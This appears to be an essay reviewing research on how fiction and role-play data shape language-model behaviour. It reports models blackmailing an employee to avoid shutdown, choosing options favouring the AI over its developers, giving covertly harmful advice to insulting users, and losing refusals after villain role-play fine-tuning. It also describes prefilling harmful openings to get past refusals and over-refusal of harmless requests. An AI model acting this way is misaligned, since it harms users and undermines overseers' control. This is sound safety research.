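The median conversation has 10 turns, but the mean is 40.41 and the longest has 11,491. The shorter half can therefore contain at most about 130,000 messages, or 12 per cent of the total. The rest are in the longer half, where a scene has more room to build. Some of these conversations are long enough for the test that Rigby and colleagues propose.

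Gosling and Dale did not check all the logs, and they warn that some may contain inappropriate material. They give no count of sexual or violent conversations. Creators most often labelled their characters as anime, fantasy or action, categories that could include both casual chats and battles.

PIPPA also differs from a collection of novels because Character.AI's model wrote about half of the messages, and its messages tended to be longer than the users'. A model fine-tuned on these logs would learn the habits of both Character.AI's model and its users. If Character.AI's model tended to escalate, the new model could learn to do so without training on more novels. Users could also discard a reply and ask for another, so their preferences influenced how each scene developed.

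### What filters remove and miss

Most developers filter web text before pretraining. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found several methods. Google's T5 developers used a list of obscene words. The developers of Falcon, an open model, blocked whole websites. Others, including the Qwen and OLMo developers, trained classifiers to recognise toxic text. Llama 3's developers detected toxic text but left it in, and used the information at a later stage.

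These methods remove very different amounts of text. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to passages of web text that mentioned known people. The obscene-word list removed between 1.6 and 4.2 per cent of the material, depending on the group mentioned. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1 per cent. Two quality filters, which discard text that looks unlike a chosen reference, removed between 11 and 45 per cent. They studied which groups of people disappear from training data and did not measure how much erotica or violent fiction gets through.

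Filters that judge one sentence at a time are poorly suited to removing an escalation script. In the story about the neighbours and their hedge, a word-list filter might delete a sentence with a slur or a gory injury but would keep the sarcasm, the shouting and the jabbed finger. The model would still be trained on the quarrel's build-up, and might miss only its worst moment. Blocking a website removes all the stories on it but misses any copies posted elsewhere.

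Quality filters can even favour fiction. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web data by training a classifier on reference text that included BookCorpus, then removing pages too unlike that text. A page that read like a self-published novel would have been more likely to stay in. This does not show how filtering changes the finished model, which controlled experiments address.

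Outsiders cannot tell how much of this material many commercial models were trained on. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of harm filtering in the reports on ten models or model families, among them GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Google's reports on Gemini and Gemma mention safety filters only in general terms. The survey also found that developers had become less open over time about their filters and data. Evidence from BookCorpus or AO3 therefore shows what was available to train on, but any estimate of how much erotica or fan fiction a commercial corpus contains would be a guess.

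### AI Dungeon from 2019 to 2021

Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player typed an action or a line of dialogue, and OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote what happened next. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on 93 hand-picked interactive stories. The game attracted 100,000 players in its first month, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

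Some players enjoyed the game's fluency with sexual content, but others complained that it introduced sexual themes unprompted. For example, when players tried to mount a dragon to travel, the scene turned sexual. Within days of the launch, Latitude's cofounder Nick Walton acknowledged the problem and said the company was working on filters. Latitude later added an optional safe mode, which blocked suggestions containing certain words. Some players thought safe mode improved the erotic writing because the model used more euphemisms.

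Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) dates the game's content problems to GPT-3, the more powerful model that Latitude added in July 2020. Wired's account shows that they began earlier, with GPT-2, so GPT-3 cannot have been the only source of the unwanted scenes.

Players also kept meeting the same characters in unrelated games, so often that the characters became a community joke. *AuroraPurgatio*, by a player called Aurora, traced them to the 93 stories. Walton had deleted the file of stories from Latitude's public code repository three days after the game's release, but Aurora recovered it from the repository's history. In May 2021, Aurora typed terms from the file into the game, including the names Doctor Kovas and Count Grey and the invented word "svelk". The models, including those based on GPT-3, tended to put the characters in the same contexts as the stories had.

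This is good evidence that the fine-tuning text affected the output, because a model is unlikely to have learned a word like "svelk" anywhere else. But Aurora's test supplied the names, so it shows only that the models had learned them. The evidence that the names appeared unprompted comes from players' reports. A model could also learn to keep a character in his old role by associating his name with a context, without learning how a scene escalates.

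In April 2021, OpenAI found that some players were using AI Dungeon to generate sexual stories involving children, and it told Latitude to act. Latitude introduced a filter so crude that it flagged a reference to an "8-year-old laptop", and it suspended some players' accounts. Players who examined the fine-tuning file then found violent and sexual material in it. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude admits that it should have screened the training stories better. It removed the unsafe material and trained a new model.

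The game continued to produce unsafe content. Latitude says this was because OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe data, and it acknowledges that some players had lost their accounts over text they did not write. Techdirt reports that in August 2021 Latitude reached a new agreement with OpenAI, under which requests that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models and the player could keep playing.

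### The leaked games

The most quoted figure about the game comes from a separate analysis by a player who found a security flaw and used it to download private adventures created over four days in April 2021. Latitude confirms the access in AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability*. The player's account, *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), covers 188,000 adventures. Of these, 31.4 per cent contained words with only a sexual meaning, rising to 46.3 per cent when the player added words that can be innocent but are often unsuitable for work. The player regarded both figures as minimums because the word lists were incomplete.

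Before counting, the player discarded everything the model had written, along with the opening prompts and some other material, which reduced 12 million actions to 3.9 million. The 31 per cent therefore measures how often players wrote sexual content, not how often the model did.

The statistics also don't show whether the player or the model introduced the sexual content. Some players set out to write erotica, and others may have been responding to a sexual turn from the model. The full logs could have helped separate the two cases by showing who used the first explicit word in each adventure, but the player who compiled the statistics deleted the logs afterward.

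### What the retraining shows

Latitude said that cleaning the 93 stories did not stop the unsafe content, which suggests that they were not its only source. The company had probably cleaned only the data for the last stage of training, while the base model still retained what it had learned from the web. Wired independently reports that OpenAI's models learned from billions of words of web text, some of it unsuitable for minors.

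This also fits the theory, because removing a story from the fine-tuning set removes one source of a pattern but does not penalise the pattern. However, training on cleaned text can sometimes suppress a pattern without an explicit penalty, as it did in Luo and colleagues' small models.

Other explanations are possible. Latitude may have missed some unsafe passages when it cleaned the stories. Players also wrote part of every scene, and a model with no tendency to escalate could still have followed their hints. The company published no counts from before and after the retraining, and it did not explain how it determined what was in OpenAI's data. It also had a reason to share the blame, since it was apologising to players it had wrongly banned.

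Latitude could have separated these causes by giving the same neutral openings to the base model, a model fine-tuned on the original stories and a model fine-tuned on the cleaned ones. If the base and cleaned models had escalated equally often, and the original model more often, the original stories would have explained the extra escalation and pretraining would have been the likely source of the rest. Without that comparison, the case supports only the conclusion that cleaning the fine-tuning data leaves the pretraining data unchanged.

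The case is weaker evidence about safety fine-tuning. The game's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models predate the refusal training that developers now give their assistants, and Latitude's main safeguards were filters outside the model. Latitude's retraining tested what happens when a developer stops training a model on unsafe stories, whereas refusal training teaches the model to decline to write them.

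## Experiments that change which stories a model is trained on

Latitude never published a comparison of models that differed only in their training stories, but several research groups have since made such comparisons by adding or removing stories at one stage of training and keeping the rest the same. Their results show that stories can change how a model behaves even outside fiction. The groups disagree about how well these changes survive later training. Most of them studied AI characters or advice rather than scenes that build towards sex or violence.

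### Pretraining with more or fewer examples of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model tends to behave like the AIs described in its training text. They compared four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text without documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's. These documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots.

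The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues call the second option misaligned because it favours the AI over the people it works for. They repeated the test after giving every model the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 preference pairs. The last column of the table gives the results when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

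| Training text | Misaligned choices, base model | Base model, on topics the synthetic documents did not cover | After post-training, with a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only near the end | 67–74% | 60–68% | 42–43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

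The good examples had by far the largest lasting effect. They also worked on topics that the synthetic documents had not covered, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Removing the AI documents helped much less, and post-training shrank the gap between the filtered and ordinary models from 14 points to 6.

Post-training might have narrowed the gap further if it had addressed these dilemmas, but most of its safety examples were about toxic language and dangerous requests. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

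The filter removed news, research and fiction together, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from stories. A smaller comparison tested fiction separately. Near the end of base-model training, the researchers added either public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI (one gave Huckleberry Finn an AI companion) or new stories about a virtuous non-human character. Both sets reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did. Tice and colleagues suggest that the fiction had less effect because much of its text is about scenery, plot and other characters. The targeted documents also had an advantage because they closely resembled the test.

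### When bad examples make a model easier to correct

The model with bad examples throughout pretraining began worse than the ordinary model but ended better, at 21 per cent against 34. If pretraining patterns simply persisted through safety training, it should have stayed worse.

Tice and colleagues think that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to target in post-training. They take this idea from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained a small open model, Olmo-1B, on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous and often abusive forum. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the forum's share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points.

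Before fine-tuning, the model whose training data included 10 per cent 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean data. It scored 49.5 against 41.4, on a scale from 0 to 100, in a test that used prompts about minority groups. After direct preference optimization, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean one, scoring 27.5 against 38.9. After training on example answers alone, it was only slightly less toxic, scoring 37.6 against 39.3.

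Li and colleagues attribute this to how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so rare concepts share directions in its hidden states with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the training text, suppressing it also disturbs those unrelated concepts. More examples give toxicity a more distinct direction, which later training can suppress with less damage. In support of this, simple classifiers identified toxic text more accurately from the hidden states of a model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than from those of the clean model.

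The researchers also tried steering, which shifts the hidden states away from toxicity as the model writes. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score to 2.6 and the clean model's to 19.8, but made both models worse at predicting ordinary text. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so everything the model learned from 4chan is still in it. Without steering, prompts optimised to produce harmful answers succeeded about equally often on both models, in 82 per cent of attempts with the 4chan model and 80 per cent with the clean one.

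Escalation scripts might behave the same way. A model trained on many violent stories could represent escalation clearly enough for safety training to suppress it, while a model trained on filtered stories might escalate less at first but be harder to correct. Timing seems to matter too. When Tice and colleagues added their bad examples only in the last tenth or last hundredth of base-model training, the models remained worse than the ordinary model after post-training. They have no clear explanation for the difference. A developer who adds violent stories in the last stage of base-model training should therefore not expect the benefit that Li and colleagues found.

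### What filters leave behind

The strictest test of filtering comes from image generation. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same image generator on collections in which between 0 and 9.6 per cent of the images were unsafe, a category that included violence, nudity and hate. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were intended to produce unsafe images.

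Raising the share of unsafe images in the training data from zero to 9.6 per cent raised the share of unsafe generated images from 16.6 to 26.4 per cent. The effect depended on the proportion of unsafe training images rather than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to more unsafe output in a collection of one million than in a collection of eight million.

The 16.6 per cent is more surprising, because that model had trained on no images that the filter judged unsafe. Some unsafe images could have slipped past it, so the researchers used four filters and discarded every image that any of them flagged. This lowered the rate only to 13.6 per cent.

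In the first version of their paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remainder to the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator. Other developers had pretrained the encoder on web data, so it could have carried unsafe associations into a model trained only on safe images. Using an encoder trained for safety reduced the rate to 9.6 per cent. But in a test added to the revised version, they removed the direction associated with unsafe content from the encoder's output, and the rate did not fall. They now think that the encoder explains only part of the problem and that the image generator can also combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures.

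A language model could do the same with scenes. If it had learned about shouting from one story and about boxing from another, it could write a fight between the two neighbours without any such fight in its training text. A violent scene in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the scene as a sequence. Filtering can work better for specialised knowledge, which a model doesn't need to write a quarrel that becomes a fight. Tice and colleagues cite research in which filtering left models without knowledge of chosen technical topics.

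About 1 per cent of the images generated from the 1,000 harmless prompts were unsafe, regardless of what the model had trained on. If stories worked the same way, training on more violent fiction would make a model more likely to write a fight when asked, but no more likely to turn a conversation about a hedge into a fight. That would count against the claim that models learn to escalate from fiction. But each output was a single image, so the experiment could not detect gradual escalation.

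Safe training was also fragile. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

### When a prompt resembles the start of a drama

Anthropic has given the clearest account of how fiction might affect a finished assistant. In 2025 it reported that models from across the industry sometimes did serious harm in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, blackmailed him.

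Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with no examples of the model using tools such as email. They believe that, without such examples, the model fell back on its pretraining prior and continued the prompt as though it were the beginning of a dramatic story, writing the AI's part as such stories usually do. They think the model most likely learned that part from science fiction.

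Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to one character. Misconduct also fell when researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs and then on ordinary chat examples, even though the stories were not about blackmail or anything else in the test.

Neither finding shows that science fiction caused the misconduct. Good stories could offset a habit that came from another source, such as news reports or real people's behaviour under threat. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether removing science fiction from pretraining stopped the blackmail. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is the closest substitute for that test, and it still chose the misaligned option 31 per cent of the time.

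Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of correcting the behaviour. They first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, with answers in which the AI did nothing wrong. This reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on new answers in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. The AI behaved well in both sets of answers, so the difference came mainly from the reasoning.

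In an even more efficient set of examples, the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant answered carefully. Three million tokens of these examples achieved as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios with reasoning, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of safety tests.

Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave), together with stories about AIs that behaved as it describes, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

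This is a better result for fiction than Tice and colleagues obtained. Anthropic's 12,000 stories came to about 30 million tokens and the rewritten novels to about 880 million, so the amount of text cannot explain the difference. The content may matter more, since Anthropic's stories narrated the character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, and many were about difficult conversations. The models also differed greatly in ability. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure what makes such stories work.

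To find out what survived later training, Anthropic gave four versions of a smaller Claude model the same reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour. Three had already trained on the constitutional documents, and two of those had also trained on high-quality example answers. The benefits of both kinds of training lasted, and the fourth version also improved. This experiment did not include the scenarios modelled on the test. Anthropic did use such scenarios to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate came close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios.

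The same thing could happen with escalation. If a developer trained a model on a few hundred scenes in which neighbours calm down, the model might pass every test about neighbours and still escalate a quarrel between two pirates.

### When later training contradicts the stories

In Anthropic's experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded the same good behaviour that the documents described. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case, where later examples conflict with earlier documents.

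One experiment used an invented shipping business in which a dispatcher chooses a vessel for each voyage. After pretraining but before fine-tuning, one model was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another was trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

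On test voyages where the two motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Both models had trained on the same examples, so the difference came from the documents. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 46 per cent of the time. The pattern held across several model sizes and with up to a billion tokens of documents.

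Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, the charter documents made a 34-percentage-point difference after training on examples, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

This is evidence that a small amount of well-aimed training can override a pattern, such as an escalation script, that a model learned from a large amount of text. It does not show that the training erased the pattern, because the model that had switched to profit could still recite the charter and still endorsed following the rules in conversation. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the profitable ship.

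The experiment may also make overriding look easier than it would be for real fiction. The charter appeared only in one late batch of documents about an invented world, whereas quarrels that turn violent appear in novels, films and news reports throughout pretraining. A model therefore has many more chances to learn that pattern.

Baines and colleagues also tested how far training carries over to situations it doesn't cover. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Their largest model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had never trained on the charter. If safety training worked similarly, teaching a model to calm some kinds of quarrel would help with other kinds, but not reliably.

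### What an assistant learns from human characters

Most escalating scenes in fiction involve people, not AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether an assistant also takes on the behaviour of human characters by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In 5,900 of them, both people are polite and the advice is good. In the other 100, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice.

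A second AI then played the user in conversations with the fine-tuned assistant about topics that were not in the stories. The assistant never gave harmful advice while the user was polite, but when the user became insulting, it gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations. In one conversation, the user asked about a circuit breaker that kept tripping in the kitchen. The assistant gave safe advice until the user became insulting, and then recommended bypassing the breaker. Before fine-tuning, the assistant gave harmful advice to insulting users in 0.3 per cent of conversations, and after fine-tuning on polite stories only, it did so in 0.9 per cent.

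Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an escalation script. The model learned from fewer than 2 per cent of its stories that one event makes a worse one likely, and it applied this in conversations that were not stories. The behaviour appeared only under certain conditions, so a developer who tested only with polite users would have missed it. Once the assistant began giving harmful advice, it usually continued for the rest of the conversation.

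But this sequence has only one step. In a related experiment, fine-tuned models produced their learned reaction even when the trigger came in the user's first message, although in the stories it always came after several turns. The models had learned to react to an event regardless of what came before it. In an escalation script, the earlier steps would also matter.

The order of training also limits what the experiment can show. GPT-4.1 had already been through safety training when it was trained on the stories, so the result shows that stories can add hidden behaviour to a finished assistant, but not that behaviour learned in pretraining survives safety training.

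A separate experiment found that models can learn preferences from narration alone. The researchers gave Kimi-K2.6 stories about a helper who always gives good advice about spreadsheets but whose body language suggests either pleasure or dislike. They then asked the model to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66 per cent of the time after the stories that suggested pleasure, 43 per cent after neutral stories and 16 per cent after those that suggested dislike. No character stated a preference in words, and fiction often conveys anger and desire in the same indirect way.

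The assistant learned more from characters similar to itself, a tendency the researchers call the affinity effect. In another set of stories, whenever someone told the characters not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive characters began talking about crows. After training on both, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 per cent. The researchers also swapped the habits between the characters to make sure that bees were not simply easier to learn.

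The effect depends on the model's current persona. When an instruction made the model dismissive, it mostly switched to the dismissive characters' habit, which it had also learned. If escalation scripts work the same way, a polite assistant might rarely show what the model learned from violent characters, but the same model could show it when a companion app has it play a hot-tempered mercenary.

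*Story Imprinting* also complicates Marks and colleagues' account, in which post-training selects a persona, because a sudden interest in bees is not typical of any kind of person a model would know from pretraining. The paper suggests that the model reacts to similar situations in similar ways, whichever character is speaking.

It is unclear how strong these effects would be in ordinary training, where stories are only part of the text. Some simple habits survived when the stories were mixed with unrelated conversations. In a base model trained on a mixture more like pretraining text, the transfer from characters to the model was much weaker.

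### Training a model to play a villain

Some developers also fine-tune models for role-play. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects safety. They fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, to play one character each, then gave every copy a standard set of harmful requests.

On average, the share of requests that the models refused fell from 98.5 to 74.8 per cent. Villains lost the most:

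| Character | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street* | 23.5% |
| Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% |
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% |

Some of the average loss probably does not come from role-play, because almost any fine-tuning can weaken safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave more toxic answers after fine-tuning on Dolly, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. This general effect cannot explain the gap of 70 percentage points between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine, since Zhao and colleagues used the same method for both.

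The gap has at least two possible causes. Training a model to speak as Freddy Krueger may bring back what it learned about him in pretraining, including how he behaves, which would support the claim about fiction. Alternatively, the villains' lines in the fine-tuning data may be harsh enough to teach bad behaviour directly. Zhao and colleagues found some of Gaston's lines especially abrasive. Fine-tuning a model on polite, harmless lines under Freddy Krueger's name would help distinguish the two explanations.

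Their remedy, safety-aware role-play fine-tuning (SaRFT), begins by finding the risky lines in each character's training data. It uses the original model under two sets of instructions. One set describes the character, and the other adds permission to be unsafe. For each training line y, written in reply to x, SaRFT calculates two scores:

s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

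Here π_ref is the original model without either set of instructions. A line counts as harmful if s_unsafe is greater than s_role. Both scores use the same π_ref, which cancels out, so a line counts as harmful if permission to be unsafe makes it more probable. For example, SaRFT would mark one of Gaston's boasts as harmful if the model gave it a probability of 0.004 with only his description and 0.01 with permission to be unsafe as well. It marked about 41 per cent of Gaston's lines as harmful and about 20 per cent of Hawking's.

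The model then trains on all the lines, but with an added penalty on the harmful ones:

L = L_CE + λ · L_KL

L_CE is the usual error in predicting the character's lines. L_KL is the KL divergence between the new model and the original on the harmful lines, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Here the original model already has safety training, so the KL penalty helps preserve it.

Zhao and colleagues tested SaRFT on ten characters and three sets of harmful requests. Llama 3 refused 95 per cent of the requests before role-play training, 73 per cent after ordinary role-play training and 87 per cent after SaRFT. Llama 3's role-play scores were also slightly higher with SaRFT than with ordinary training. SaRFT recovered most of the lost refusals in Qwen 2.5 and more than half in Gemma 2.

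Most of the benefit came from the penalty itself, and less from the choice of lines. When the researchers applied the penalty to randomly chosen lines, Llama 3 refused 83 per cent of requests. This suggests that about 10 of the 14 points SaRFT regained came from keeping the model close to the original, regardless of which lines were penalized.

SaRFT shows that a developer can train a convincing character while keeping most of the model's safety training. Its tests used direct requests for harmful help, so they did not measure whether the character escalates conflicts within a scene. A model could refuse every such request and still turn a quarrel into a fight several turns later.

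### Sexual and violent scenes

None of these experiments counted how often a neutral scene turned sexual or violent. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a plan that might have come closer, which was to fine-tune models on sexually explicit text and see whether their behaviour changed more widely. The author dropped the plan because many of the most promising models did not refuse sexual requests regularly enough before fine-tuning.

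The author instead fine-tuned a Llama model on about 2,000 accurate answers full of swearing. The model became crude and sometimes selfish, but most of its answers were harmless and suited the kind of person who swears a lot. The experiment was small and relied heavily on the author's own judgment of the answers, but it suggests that taboo language can change a model's manner without making it broadly dangerous. The training answers were factual and had no plot, so they could not have taught the model to escalate a scene.

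A model that writes permitted romance and fight scenes also has to learn when to escalate sex or violence. This is harder to teach and to test than a rule against blackmail, where a developer can aim for a model that never does it.

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of good behaviour worked better than removing bad ones. One similar approach for fiction would be to keep the stories in which a quarrel becomes a brawl and add many in which it ends with an apology or with someone going indoors. A model trained on both could learn which details of a scene lead to each ending.

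The method of *Story Imprinting* could test whether models learn the order of events in such scenes. One model would train on stories in which the neighbours' quarrel escalates step by step into a fight. Another would train on the same incidents in scrambled order, so that the two training sets had almost the same vocabulary and amount of violence. If only the first model began to escalate new quarrels, the order of events would be the likely cause.

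## How deep refusal training goes

Researchers have compared models before and after safety fine-tuning to find out what it does to patterns learned from fiction, and they have usually focused on refusals. Refusal training could leave these patterns in place if it changes only part of each reply or only part of the network.

### The first few tokens

When given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) investigated how much of a model's safety depends on these openings.

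The first tests used base models. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the share fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining usually keep declining, so a developer could make a model look safe by changing little more than its first words.

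To check whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models token by token. They took a harmful answer y to each instruction x, written by another model, and calculated at each position k

KL(π_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)).

The two models receive the same instruction and the same beginning of a harmful answer, and the KL divergence measures how differently they would continue it. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards for both the Llama 2 and Gemma pairs. The term "shallow alignment" comes from this result and means safety training that mainly changes the first few words of a reply.

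The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that it starts multiplied by the probability that it continues once started. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.9 in a base model. If training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of a harmful answer falls from 63 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, but an answer that starts harmfully still continues that way nine times in ten. The Llama 2 chat model behaved somewhat like this. It almost never gave harmful answers by itself, but it produced harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0 per cent when they supplied 40.

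The usual training data helps to explain this. People who write example refusals do not write half of a harmful answer first. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, there are almost no harmful continuations for the reward to penalise.

Qi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful instructions, paired with answers that often began harmfully, for up to 100 tokens, and then switched to a refusal. They added ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. Afterwards, when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in only 2.8 per cent of cases, and when given 40, in 4.5 per cent. Its predictions at later positions also differed more from the base model's than before, and its score on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Refusal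 training therefore does not have to be shallow. However, the test closely resembled the new examples, and fine-tuning on harmful answers could still undo the deeper training.

Harmless fine-tuning matters more for companion apps. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. When they repeated the training with a penalty that kept the first five tokens of each reply close to the original model's predictions and constrained later tokens only weakly, the rate was 3.2 per cent and the summaries were almost as good. The training had apparently weakened refusals mainly by changing how replies began. Gemma remained almost as safe after training on the same task, with or without the penalty.

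### Why later tokens change so little

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* attributes the shallowness of refusal training to language models' tendency to continue a reply the way it began. Given the opening words of a refusal, a base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so it learns little from the later words of an example refusal.

The paper proves a version of this. Suppose the base model gives every later token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its later predictions, which determines how strongly training can adjust them, is then smaller than

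C · √(2ε),

where C is a constant that depends on the network. If the model gives each later token a probability of 0.99, the factor √(2ε) is about 0.14, so training has little effect on those tokens. But in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability levelled off at around 0.5. At that value the factor is 1, and the bound is too loose to imply anything about shallowness. The paper acknowledges that its measurements support only a softer version of the assumption.

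Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose a different cause in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. The early tokens of a reply influence all the predictions that follow, so the parameters behind them receive a stronger training signal than those behind later tokens. On harmful requests, the divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B was about 1.8 at the start of a reply and about 0.5 late in it.

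They also examined which tokens the base model still favoured more than the chat model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, with little explicitly harmful content. This is some evidence against the idea that violent or sexual material in particular survives in the later part of a reply, but it is not decisive because a violent sentence consists largely of common words. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of release rather than from safety training.

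Both accounts concern how a reply continues, which is different from how it escalates. On the scale used earlier, where 3 is shouting and 5 is a fight, a model that simply continued a scene would keep a shouting match at level 3, however the scene had got there, and would keep a calm conversation calm. The same tendency would produce a fight only if the model had already learned that such scenes usually end in one, which is the claim at issue.

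But scenes often change direction partway through, and safety training that protects the opening of a reply can fail to stop a harmful turn later on. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tested Llama 2 on replies that began as refusals and then turned harmful. After ordinary refusal training, the model kept producing harmful text in 77 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on how much harmful text it was given. Qi and colleagues' deeper training reduced this to between 18 and 34 per cent. Training the model to recover from a harmful turn at any point in a reply reduced it to between 3 and 6 per cent.

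### Training that reaches further into a reply

Some newer methods teach a model to reason about a request before it answers. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their example answers distinguish a request's safe and unsafe interpretations, help with the safe one and explain the concern about the unsafe one.

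They fine-tuned base models on about 1,300 of these examples and 12,000 general ones. Llama 3 8B then gave at least partly helpful replies to 98.8 per cent of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 57.4 per cent after training on general examples alone. It also handled harmful requests slightly more safely.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the token-by-token comparison on 1,000 refusals. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the divergence from the base model stayed high well past the first five tokens and far exceeded that of the official chat versions. The researchers regard this as deeper alignment. But the refusals were replies to harmless prompts that the models had been trained to answer, so the result is weak evidence about harmful text. A new style of answering would also raise the divergence, whether or not it made the model safer.

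*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. If the first tokens largely determine the rest of a reply, a developer can use them for an explicit safety decision. On each turn, the model assesses the user's goal, writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards its behaviour on the last turn of each training conversation. In one version, a fixed rule checks the written decision. In the other, a second model judges the reply, and the first model can also choose to redirect the conversation safely.

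The researchers tested the method on conversations in which the user spreads a harmful aim over several innocent-looking messages. The table gives the average share of safe replies in five such tests, the share in the one human-written test, and, from a separate test, the share of harmless prompts the model refused.

| Model and training | Safe replies, average | Safe replies, hand-written test | Harmless prompts refused |
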